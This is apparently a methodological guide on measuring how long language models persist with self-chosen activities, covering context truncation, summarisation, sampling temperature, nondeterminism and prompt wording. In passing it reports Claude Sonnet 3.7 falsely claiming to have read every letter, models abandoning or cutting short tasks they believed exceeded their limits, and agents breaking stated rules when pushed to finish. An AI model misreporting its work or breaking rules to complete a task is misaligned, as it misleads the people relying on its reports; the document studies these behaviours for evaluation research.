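Many runs pass a context boundary without restarting. When the history grows too long, the harness may truncate it, cutting off the oldest part. The run continues, but its beginning is no longer in the model's context.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters. Their harness kept only the last 100 actions and cut the text of each reply to 80 characters. Claude Sonnet 4 often stalled in loops after 5 to 10 minutes of a 20-minute session, particularly when entering rooms cost coins. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in over 95% of test runs. After 300 to 400 seconds, it began to wait and claimed to have visited every room and answered every letter, though it had read only a fraction of the 80 letters.

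Tagliabue and Dung suspect that lost information was the cause. The harness gave the number of letters only at the start, so the number eventually dropped out of the context window, although "read letter" remained on the list of actions. When they added a count, Sonnet 3.7 treated it as a target and started reading all the letters. They then removed the count and shortened the model's sessions to ten minutes.

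Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4 ran on the same code and largely avoided the loops. The window can explain a stall only if the model had already taken more than 100 actions when it stalled, which anyone can check in the published logs of the 90 sessions. A more direct test would be to repeat the sessions with the full history and see whether the stalls disappear.

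Truncation can make a model look more or less persistent than it is. If the menu of activities appears only at the beginning, a model that has solved puzzles for 100 turns will have nothing but puzzles in a 100-turn window, and it may keep solving them because the alternatives are no longer there. It may also solve a puzzle again after losing the record that it finished it. But a model may also abandon a project because its reason for starting is no longer in the window. Repeating the menu with every tool result keeps the alternatives in the window, and the count of new work described earlier catches repeated puzzles.

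### When the harness summarises

Most current harnesses use compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary instead of cutting them. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rule. When the history fills 80% of the context window, the harness prompts the model to summarise it and keeps only the initial instructions and the ten latest events word for word.

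A summary of a free-choice period can make an activity look like an assigned task, because the model writing it usually includes what someone would need to continue. A few turns of idle tinkering may become "the agent is building a flock simulator and still has to add wind", so the next turn starts from something close to a task description. A summary can also omit a side project that the model would have gone back to. The tester should therefore save every summary and label whether it contains plans, as with notes. A summary limited to completed actions is a useful comparison.

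Devoto and colleagues also let models decide when and what to summarise. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on assigned tasks, with space for 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 chose to summarise in only 4% of tasks, while the other three did so in 42% to 53%. When GPT-6.1 Sol summarised, its context typically shrank by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.5 for Opus 5.5.

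The method of managing context can greatly affect performance. On a set of questions about US government finances, with space for 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the harness managed the context and 56% when the model managed it. The questions were assigned, but a model that loses track of an assigned task could also lose track of one it chose. A tester comparing models should use the same fixed rule for all of them, because otherwise each will see a different amount of its earlier context.

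Some harnesses clear the context completely and start a new one with a handover document. Anthropic distinguishes this reset from compaction, in which the same agent continues with a shortened history. A reset creates a true context boundary, but the handover is designed to serve as a plan. Developers therefore intend a high rate of resumption after a standard handover, so that rate provides little information about the activity. A persistence test should use a handover that records the state of the work without specifying the next step.

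### Models that wrap up early

A context limit can also affect a model before the model reaches it. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, an AI lab, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the end of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished, apparently because it expected to run out of space, even when it had plenty. Developers call this behaviour context anxiety, though the name needn't imply a feeling.

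In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied anxiety-driven failures using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. They counted a failure as anxiety-driven when the model gave up and claimed that the solution would exceed its limits, although all the puzzles fitted within them. These made up 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, 41.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

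Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimation leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimates after the model had finished, so a model that had just called the puzzle too long may have given a high estimate to be consistent with what it had said.

The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 contrasts with Anthropic's tests of long coding tasks, where the model wrapped up early so often that compaction wasn't enough and the harness needed full resets. The puzzle required one long answer and the coding tasks took many turns, so testing one kind of task can't rule out the problem in the other. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness.

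A newer model still does something similar. When Devoto and colleagues' harness warned models that their 64,000 tokens were nearly used up, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave its final answer, while the other three mostly summarised their history and continued. Giving an answer may be reasonable when a task is nearly done, but in a free-choice period it would end a stretch, and the tester might conclude that the model had lost interest.

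Such an ending isn't right-censored in the usual sense, because the model stopped before the harness made it stop. The tester can look for it by recording how full the context was at the end of each stretch. Endings that cluster just below the limit, or just after a warning, suggest that the limit caused them. The tester can also leave usage meters and warnings out of the harness, and search the transcripts for remarks about running out of room.

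### Running the test at several history lengths

Truncation, summaries and expected limits can all change the result, so a persistence test should run at two or more history lengths. Devoto and colleagues' range of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens is a good example, but two or three well-separated lengths will often be enough. Everything else should stay the same, including the menu, the turn limit and the rule for handling old turns. The runs must also be long enough to overflow the shorter history, or the model receives the same text in both conditions.

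In an invented example, a model can see either its last 20 turns or its whole history, and every run can last up to 200 turns. If the median stretch on the simulator is about 40 turns in both conditions, the amount of visible history doesn't affect the result much. If it is 12 turns with the short history and 40 with the full one, the model needs the older transcript to keep going. That could be because the transcript holds useful information or because a long series of similar turns makes another more likely. Replacing the old turns with a short factual record would help distinguish these explanations, since it keeps the information but removes the repetition.

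If the stretch is longer with the short history, the tester should check whether the model is repeating work it can no longer see, as in the example of the puzzle solved twice. If the stretches end at about the same fraction of the available space in both conditions, the model is probably responding to the limit. A shorter window only approximates a much longer run, as Devoto and colleagues say of their own design, so a claim about persistence over days still needs runs that last for days.

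## How temperature and sampling change the result

Sampling temperature, like the amount of visible history, can change how long a model stays with an activity. In the calculation below, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 more than triples the average stretch, although the chance of continuing on any one turn hardly changes. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove chance from the measurement creates other problems.

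### From one turn to a whole stretch

Suppose that after every turn on an activity, the model continues with the same probability q. A stretch lasts exactly n turns if the model continues n − 1 times and then stops, which has probability q^(n−1) · (1 − q). The average length is therefore

E = Σ_n n · q^(n−1) · (1 − q) = 1 / (1 − q)

When q is close to 1, a small change in q has a large effect on the average number of turns. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average from 10 turns to 20, and raising it to 0.99 brings the average to 100.

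Now suppose that the model has only two options, "continue" and "stop", and that the score (or logit) of "continue" is higher by d. At temperature T, the sampling formula gives

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), and so E = 1 + exp(d/T)

The following table shows the results for d = 3.

| Temperature | Chance of continuing | Average stretch without a limit | Average stretch with a 50-turn limit | Stretches that reach turn 50 |
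|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 88.1% | 8 turns | 8 turns | 0.2% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 21 turns | 19 turns | 9% |
| 0.7 | 98.6% | 74 turns | 36 turns | 51% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 404 turns | 47 turns | 89% |
| 0 | 100% | never ends | 50 turns | 100% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the chance of continuing at each turn by about 3 percentage points and lengthens the average stretch from 21 turns to 74. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), and the model never stops. A turn limit hides much of the difference because most stretches at low temperatures reach it.

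The result depends only on d/T, the gap between the scores divided by the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 has the same effect as raising the gap from 3 to about 4.3, so the stretches alone can't show whether a model favours an activity more strongly or ran at a lower temperature. Giving two models the same temperature doesn't solve this, since one model's scores may be more spread out than the other's.

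### What the calculation leaves out

A real turn contains many tokens, and any of them can switch the model to another activity. For example, if a turn had 400 tokens and each had a 0.01% chance of doing so, the model would stay with one activity for about 25 turns on average. Doubling the chance per token to 0.02% would cut the average to 13.

A lower temperature can shorten a stretch as well as lengthen it, because there is usually more than one way to continue. Suppose that "stop" is a single token with a probability of 25% at temperature 1, while five other tokens, at 15% each, all lead to more work. The average stretch is 4 turns at temperature 1 and 2.8 at 0.5. Greedy decoding picks "stop" at the first opportunity, because no other single token is as likely.

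The value of q is not constant either. If the self-reinforcing repetition that Xu and colleagues measured in sentences also applies to whole turns, a model is most likely to leave an activity early on, and very short and very long stretches will be more common than the formula predicts. Finishing a piece of work has the opposite effect because it gives the model a natural point to stop.

Many services also use top-p sampling, which can matter more than the temperature. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. In the two-option example at temperature 1, "continue" has a probability of 95.3%. If p is 0.95, "continue" alone meets the threshold, so the sampler drops "stop" and a stretch that would have averaged 21 turns never ends.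 Testers should therefore report the temperature, top-p and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the top-ranked tokens.

To check whether the two-option calculation fits a particular model, a tester can run the model at two temperatures and compute T · ln(E − 1) for each. If the calculation fits, the two results match because both equal d. The turn limit has to be high enough that few stretches reach it.

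### Why temperature 0 is not neutral

Temperature 1 leaves the model's computed probabilities as they are. Temperature 0 changes them the most, giving every token except the top choice a probability of zero. A model that would leave the puzzles on one turn in twenty at temperature 1 may therefore appear never to leave them at temperature 0. In the extreme case, two tokens have equal scores, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that greedy decoding then typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary. A model with no preference between puzzles and articles could therefore choose puzzles every time.

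Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can also change how well a model performs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 (63.5%) and 0 (63.8%), though its usual temperature is already close to zero. Setting both models to 0 would therefore have put only DeepSWE-preview at a disadvantage.

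Temperature can even affect whether a model acts. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small models work through 50 simulated clinical tasks, such as ordering a test for a patient, five times each. At temperature 0.05, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one of the five runs on 21 tasks. At 0.7, it did so on 43. Part of this rise is automatic, because five varied runs offer more chances of an order than five similar ones. Still, a tester who used only the low temperature would have concluded that the model placed no order on most tasks.

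Low temperatures also encourage loops that can be mistaken for persistence. Pipis and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduces looping because the model explores more, but doesn't correct the learning errors behind the loops. If long stretches of apparent persistence disappear when the temperature rises slightly, the tester should check whether they consisted of repeated steps.

The provider's default setting is a sensible main condition for a persistence test because most people use the model that way. Repeating the test at a second temperature shows how much the result depends on temperature.

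### Why identical requests can differ

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different responses to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds the numbers for each request. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, this is enough to change which one scores higher.

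Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same prompt at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines changed the software so that the order in which the model's calculations add numbers no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

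Bellibatlu and colleagues found the same pattern on their own computer. When they sent requests one at a time at temperature 0, each of twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting gave 20 identical responses. When other requests ran alongside, four of the twelve gave responses that differed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same dependence on batches. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter. They found the largest effects in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to an entirely different chain of thought.

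Agents have even more room to diverge, because each action changes what they read next. For DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues report that two runs on the same task typically differed from the 5th token at temperature 1 and from the 56th at temperature 0. Most runs contain thousands of tokens, so temperature 0 delayed the split only briefly. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and failed the task, while the second searched a whole folder and solved it. In a free-choice period, a similar split could lead one run to puzzles and another to articles.

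Ten runs at temperature 0 are neither identical nor a fair sample of what the model does at its usual setting. How much they vary depends partly on how busy the server was. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that rounding also shifts the probabilities at higher temperatures, so it could affect results there too. The effect on the average is probably small. In the two-option example at temperature 1, raising the gap from 3 to 3.01 lengthens the average stretch from 21.1 turns to 21.3.

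### Seeds, and services that accept no settings

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random draws. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the sampler picks the same tokens. But fixing the seed doesn't remove rounding differences or stop a website or database from changing between runs. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is fixed.

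Fixing the seed lets a tester replay a run, but it doesn't make the result more reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that five runs with one seed are a single draw repeated five times. If a model starts a puzzle in all five, the tester has learned little more than from the first. Independent runs need different seeds, and the tester should record them.

Some newer models don't accept these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, temperature, top-p and top-k are no longer supported, and the service ignores any values sent. OpenRouter describes the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. A harness could therefore log "temperature 0" for every run even though the setting had no effect. If a service's documentation is unclear, the tester can send the same open-ended request 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If both sets of responses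 are equally varied, the setting probably does nothing.

When a service offers no control, the tester can still do several things:

- **Report the gap.** The write-up should list the settings as unavailable instead of giving a number, and include the model version, the dates and the effort level.
- **Alternate the conditions.** If all the interrupted runs take place on Monday and all the fresh runs on Friday, a change in the service could look like an effect of the interruption. Alternating between them spreads any such change over both groups.
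- **Use another model for the temperature test.** An open-weight model on the tester's own computer can show how sensitive the design is to temperature, although the size of the effect may not carry over.

Changing the effort level alters how much the model reasons as well as how varied its responses are, so it is not a substitute for changing the temperature.

### Counting agreement among samples

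To estimate agreement among samples, the tester counts the pairs of runs that chose the same activity. If n_k of the n runs chose activity k, the estimate is

A = Σ_k n_k (n_k − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

Suppose seven of ten runs choose puzzles, two choose articles and one stops at once. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different runs, of which 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44 match, so agreement is 0.49. Adding up the squared shares would give 0.54, which is too high because it also counts every run as a match with itself.

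The choice of categories also affects the result. If the tester merges articles and stopping into "anything but puzzles", 7 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 48 pairs match and agreement rises to 0.53, although the model's behavior is the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar effect in 1,140 runs with six models. The agents reliably used the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests, so agreement would be high for the choice of tool and lower for the exact call.

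Counting matching pairs has an advantage over checking whether all the runs matched, because the expected share of matching pairs doesn't depend on the number of runs. If a model chooses puzzles 95% of the time and articles otherwise, ten runs will include at least one mismatch 40% of the time, and fifty runs 92% of the time, so a larger study would make the same model look less consistent. The expected share of matching pairs is about 0.9 in both cases. The estimate is still crude with very few runs. Szeider's three runs per model, for instance, allow only three possible values: 0, 1/3 and 1.

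Agreement also depends on temperature. If a single token decides between three activities with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1, agreement is 0.54. The same scores give 0.39 at temperature 2, 0.83 at temperature 0.5, and 1 under greedy decoding. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' clinical tasks, the share of run pairs with different orders (one minus agreement) rose between temperatures 0.05 and 0.7, from 0.08 to 0.29 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.33 to 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B. A high agreement score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the temperature.

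### A stable first choice

In Ou's restarts, Claude always built the Game of Life and Codex always built a to-do app. This is an informal observation, and Ou doesn't report how many restarts each agent had. The number matters because a model that builds the Game of Life 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of building it in five straight restarts, but only about a 1% chance of building it in twenty. Ou also used the same model versions throughout and didn't control the temperature. If the temperature was low, the restarts may have shown only which project had the highest score, not by how much.

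Even if a model chose the same first project in a thousand identical restarts, this would show that its first choice is stable, not that it would persist with the project. It could choose the Game of Life every time and abandon it after two turns.

Ou's agents did keep going within each experiment. They ran for 42 rounds, and in each new round the agent set itself a goal based on what the previous one had left on the computer. Claude kept returning to its Game of Life simulation. But the fresh starts already produced the Game of Life every time, so the files from earlier rounds could not have raised the rate. Ou could have tested whether the files had any effect by putting a half-built to-do app on Claude's computer and observing whether Claude continued it or started the Game of Life instead.

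### Repeating one condition

To test whether their results were stable, Kozachek and Srivastava reran all ten models in the city budget workplace with the instruction "Do what you want.", using the same 15 seeds per model. They then compared how often each model produced a file or set itself a task between the two runs.

The models ranked similarly both times, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude were the most productive in both sets, and four models produced nothing in either. The correlation largely reflects the gap between these two groups, so it doesn't show that individual rates were stable.

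Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 8 of 15 runs in the first set and in all 15 in the second. By chance alone, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1% of such comparisons for a given model. One such gap among ten models is less surprising, but Apertus 8B also rose, from 11 runs to 15. Identical seeds should have made the two sets more alike, so the seeds evidently gave little control over the outcome.

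Some conditions changed between the two sets. The provider no longer offered Claude Sonnet 4, so Kozachek and Srivastava replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the new model through Claude Code, a program that accepts neither a temperature nor a seed. They also reached Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through a different Google service, Vertex AI. These changes could explain why Claude's production fell from 6 runs to 4 and Gemini's from 2 to 1, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

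Temperature and sampling settings can't explain the change in Llama's results, because Kozachek and Srivastava report no change in how they ran that model. Its provider may have altered the hardware, numerical precision or software without notice. Hydari and Iqbal list such changes among the sources of variation that fixing the random seed usually can't remove in a hosted service.

A persistence study can check for changes in the service by repeating one condition at the end, with the same model and settings. If the model persists for an average of 20 turns in the repeat, up from 12, then a difference of 8 turns between two conditions run weeks apart could come from changes in the service alone.

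## How the wording of prompts and re-prompts changes the result

A single sentence can change how long a model keeps at an activity, even when the model, sampling settings and service stay the same. That sentence can be in the opening prompt, a re-prompt or a status message. The opening prompt appears once and usually stays at the top of the context. The harness sends a re-prompt each time it calls the model again. A status message contains a fact, such as the number of files read so far, but no request, and the harness usually attaches it to a tool result or a re-prompt. Testers should vary the three separately, because otherwise they can mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

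### Rewording the opening prompt

Kozachek and Srivastava tested how much their results depended on exact wording. They wrote two new versions each of "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task.", then ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B ten times with each of the four new versions in every workplace, for a total of 320 runs. The table shows the share of Llama's runs that produced an artifact or a self-chosen task.

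| New wording | City budget | Hospital | College | Waterways | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The rates range from 30% to 100%, but with ten runs per cell, much of this spread could be chance. If Llama's true rate had been 76% (its overall average) in all 16 cells, the rates would still typically span about 45 points. But chance can't easily explain why "No task has been assigned to you." had the lowest rate in every workplace. It led to production in 17 of 40 runs, compared with 32 of 40 for "There is currently no task for you to complete.", which means nearly the same thing.

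The wording did not change the kind of output each model produced. Under every wording, Llama's files were all boilerplate, while Qwen wrote no boilerplate and its files agreed with the records. Qwen produced output in 30% of runs or fewer in 15 of its 16 cells. But how often it requested guidance varied widely with the wording. In the college workplace, it wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original "Do what you want.", in no runs with one new version and in every run with the other. If the harness had offered an "ask" action, the tester might have concluded, depending on the wording, either that Qwen always asks or that it never does.

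These runs are less informative about persistence itself. In the city budget workplace, Llama never ended a run under any of the new wordings, so the 50-turn limit would have hidden any difference in how long it would keep going. Comparing the new wordings with the original ones is also risky, because Llama's production changed so much when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one condition with the same wording.

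A larger change in meaning had less effect. Kozachek and Srivastava ran another 600 runs with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", which names the files and implies that they contain work. For the nine models that they could run in both sets, production rose from 17% under the open-ended prompts to 19%, and reading fell from 97% to 90%. The files contained decisions that a model could settle from the records, such as pending reviews, but the models worked on such a decision in only 3.1% of runs, down from 4.3%.

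Some models shifted by more than these averages. Llama's production rose from 34% to 60%, and Apertus 8B's fell from 90% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the decisions in 87% of its runs, but most of the open-ended runs had used the older Sonnet 4, so the wording may not explain the difference. Overall, how close two prompts are in meaning is a poor predictor of how similar their results will be.

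### Asking a model what it would like to discuss

Before Tagliabue and Dung built their virtual rooms of letters, they looked for topics that each of their three Claude models favoured. They gave each model three prompts, 100 times each, at temperature 1. The first was "Please feel free to talk about anything you want, any topic you like." The other two asked what the model would "most like to talk about or work on", one ending with "if you could select anything" and the other with "if given complete freedom". Claude 3.5 Haiku then extracted five keywords from each response.

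With the first prompt, Claude Opus 4's most frequent keywords were "liminal" (31 mentions) and "spaces" (29), and "consciousness" was not in the top ten. When the model was asked what it would most like to discuss if it could choose anything, "consciousness" came first (74). When the prompt mentioned "complete freedom", "understanding" came first (84), followed by "consciousness" (49). Claude Sonnet 3.7's top keyword also changed with each prompt, from "evolution" to "AI" to "creativity".

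Part of the change probably comes from what the prompts ask for. The first invites the model to start talking, whereas "most like" asks it to rank topics and name a favourite. Tagliabue and Dung note that Opus 4's responses to the first prompt often hinted at consciousness and understanding without using those words, so the keyword counts may exaggerate the shift. The phrase "complete freedom" seems to have affected Sonnet 3.7's answers. When Tagliabue and Dung tried the ending "if given 500 tokens to do so", the model's answers closely matched those for "if you could select anything".

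The wording of the prompts used to find a model's preferred topic can affect a later persistence test. Tagliabue and Dung used the leading keywords from all three prompts to write the letters for each model's preferred room. If they had used only the first prompt, Opus 4's room might have been about liminal spaces, and the time it spent there would have measured persistence with a different topic. Using more wordings reduces this risk. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used 36 short openings that name no topic, with one drawn at random for each text.

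### Adding or removing encouragement

*TerraLingua* (2026) tests motivational language in a simulated world. Its 20 agents run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and must find food to survive. They can also reproduce and leave texts for one another. The researchers varied the closing remarks of the system prompt and ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

| Closing remarks | Average survival of the population | Texts per agent |
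|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| No set goal, free to choose | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Driven to create and innovate | 108 steps | 9.6 |

The agents with the creative prompt wrote a lot, neglected food and soon died out, even though the prompt also mentioned balancing creativity with survival. The first two rows are more relevant to a persistence test. When agents were told they were free to choose, the number of texts per agent more than doubled, while the populations survived for about as long. But those remarks also listed things to do, including exploring, cooperating, competing and uncovering the world's hidden mechanics, and the list may have had more effect than being told they were free.

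Even without the remarks, the prompt was not neutral, because it still described each agent as "an autonomous living being" and stated that it would die if its energy ran out, which is a reason to look for food. The survival figures describe populations, not individuals, since no agent lived longer than 100 steps.

A tester could reuse this design and add a version that grants freedom without listing any activities. Szeider's opening message would be a good candidate because it contained the line "you must proactively choose what to explore", which leaves little room for doing nothing. Running the same models without that line would show how much of their activity depended on it.

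### Counters, clocks and budgets

Tagliabue and Dung's pilot runs show that a plain fact can work like an instruction. When they tried to keep Claude Sonnet 3.7 from stalling, the model treated the stated total of 80 letters as a target. When given a count for each room, "You have read X out of 20 letters", it finished all the letters in a room before moving on.

Both counters would have distorted a measure of persistence. The count for each room lengthens the model's stay in that room, whatever the letters are about. The overall total increases reading in every room, so it could hide differences in how persistent the model is with different topics. Tagliabue and Dung give no figures for these pilots, so the size of the effects is unknown.

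Information about time can have a large effect too. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract under a time limit. When the agents were told the limit only at the start, 4% of 300 negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 32% when they were also told the seconds remaining at every turn. Repeating the original limit at every turn did not reliably have the same effect, so reminders of the deadline alone don't explain the improvement. In a free-choice period, a countdown might similarly lead a model to wrap up a puzzle it would otherwise have continued.

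Some status messages include orders. The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the model's budget use at every 10%. When the budget is nearly exhausted, it sends "FINISH NOW", and the model has to submit its best answer on that turn. A tester who reuses a harness built for assigned tasks should remove such orders, along with any usage warnings. If one has to stay, the tester should count a stretch that ends just after it as ended by the harness.

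### What four re-prompts imply

Suppose a model has solved a puzzle and written a closing remark without calling a tool. To continue the run, the harness has to send a message, and any message will carry a suggestion about what to do next.

"Continue" presupposes that the model is in the middle of an activity and asks for more of it. After a closing remark, it also implies that the model stopped too soon.

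"What next?" suggests that one thing is over and another should follow, so it favours a switch. Because it is a question, the model may also answer it without acting on it, for example by listing five ideas without starting any. The tester has to decide beforehand how to label such a turn.

An empty message contains no request, so the end of the transcript has more influence. When Liu and colleagues hid the task, a visible next step was often enough to make a model act, and a half-solved puzzle could have the same effect. A model might also take the empty message for a mistake and ask whether anyone is there. If the interface rejects empty messages, a fixed line that identifies the message as automatic is a reasonable substitute.

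"You may stop" is the only one of the four that mentions stopping, and a model trained to be helpful may treat the permission as a hint to stop. The details of the permission also matter. Ensign and colleagues found that how often models left conversations varied substantially with the wording of the prompt. They also describe the exit tool that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, with instructions to use it only as a last resort after many attempts to redirect the conversation. A more balanced re-prompt would be "You may continue, do something else or stop", with the order of the three options rotated between runs.

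### Experiments that compare re-prompts

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Unfinished-Bench*. They gave 12 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule. In the persistence condition, the opening text included an instruction to see the task through. If the model stopped early, the harness sent up to six re-prompts, each with a line identifying it as automatic and a request to "keep going until you have finished the requested task". The rate of violations of rules in internal documents rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and the median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41.

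Lee and colleagues also tested re-prompts that contained only the identifying line. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations did not differ significantly from those in runs without re-prompts. The request to keep going therefore seems to matter more than calling the model again. However, these comparisons had half as many runs as the main ones, so they could have missed smaller effects.

The opening text also accounts for much of the main result. In half of the 439 pairs of runs with a violation only in the persistence condition, the violation came before any re-prompt. This proportion varied between models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the violation came after a re-prompt in 15 of 19 such pairs on document rules, whereas most of Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next's violations of rules stated by the user came before one. A tester who changes the opening prompt and the re-prompt together can't tell which of them kept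 the model working.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared two instructions using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The other told the model to continue "as long as you can proceed confidently" and otherwise to stop and report the problem. When the model stopped before the task was over, a script told it to continue but did not respond to its report. The second instruction raised average scores on a set of visual puzzle games by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points and usually helped in mazes, but the models also used more tokens with it. It made little difference on practical command-line tasks.

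An invitation to stop can lead to more work if the harness treats every stop as a pause. A tester measuring persistence in tokens might have concluded that the model was more persistent when the wording let it stop. Rodionov used the same instruction in the opening prompt and in every re-prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) comes closer to the comparison a persistence test needs. Its simulated user is silent ("(No user response.)"), agrees ("Okay, continue."), delegates ("I trust you. Keep going.") or asks whether the agent is confident in what it just did. None of these messages refers to the content of the task. The delegating and questioning users each draw on ten interchangeable phrasings, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording.

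The researchers also had to switch off three messages that their framework sends in the user's name, two of which ask the agent to keep going. Anyone using an existing framework should check for such messages before comparing re-prompts. In all three studies the models had an assigned task, so "keep going" had a clear meaning. With no task, the same words could have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if the model takes them as its assignment.

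### Crossing the wordings in one design

The tester can separate the effects of the opening prompt and the re-prompt by testing every combination of the two. Two opening prompts and four re-prompts give eight conditions, and 50 runs of each make 400 in total. Each run uses only one re-prompt, which the harness sends only when the model has responded without calling a tool. Status messages either stay the same in all conditions or include a counter in half of each condition's runs.

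The response in which the model first stops is worth recording separately, because it shows where the run would have ended without a re-prompt. It can also be used to check the design. Before the first re-prompt, runs with the same opening have received identical text, whichever re-prompt they get later, so they should differ only by chance. This check works only if the opening doesn't describe the re-prompts.

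The following results are invented. They show how many of 100 runs stayed with the same activity after the first re-prompt.

| Re-prompt | Runs on puzzles | Runs on articles |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue." | 96 | 94 |
| "What next?" | 41 | 22 |
| Empty message | 78 | 55 |
| "You may stop." | 37 | 18 |

The share of runs that stay with puzzles ranges from 37% to 96% depending on the re-prompt, so a single figure would depend more on the re-prompt than on the model. The difference between activities is more consistent. With three of the messages, the share is 19 to 23 points higher for puzzles. With "Continue", almost every run stays with either activity, and the difference disappears. A tester who used only that message would have concluded that the model persists equally with both.

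The opening may also change the effect of the re-prompt. For example, "You may stop" might end most runs that began with "You have no assigned task." but few that began with "Do what you want." An average over the two openings would then describe neither accurately, so the tester should report all eight conditions separately.

### Running several equivalent wordings

"Continue" and "What next?" differ in meaning, so different results are no surprise. The tester also needs to know how much the result changes between sentences that are supposed to mean the same, as Kozachek and Srivastava's did. The procedure is simple:

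1. Before the main runs, write four or five versions of the opening prompt and of each re-prompt. Ask someone who doesn't know the expected result to check that no version names an activity, implies an assignment or mentions stopping when the others don't.
2. Fix the list, along with any grounds for dropping a version, such as a high rate of invalid actions. An unwelcome result is not a ground for dropping one.
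3. Run all the versions during the same period, alternating between them.
4. Report the result for every version, the lowest and highest values, and whether the main comparison holds in each.

The spread between wordings means little without enough runs of each. If four wordings all had a true rate of 76%, 40 runs of each would still typically produce a gap of about 14 points between the lowest and highest observed rates. Llama's gap with the four new wordings was about 52 points, so most of it probably reflects the wording. With ten runs of each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of more than 25 points, making a moderate effect of wording hard to detect.

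## Estimating persistence and its uncertainty

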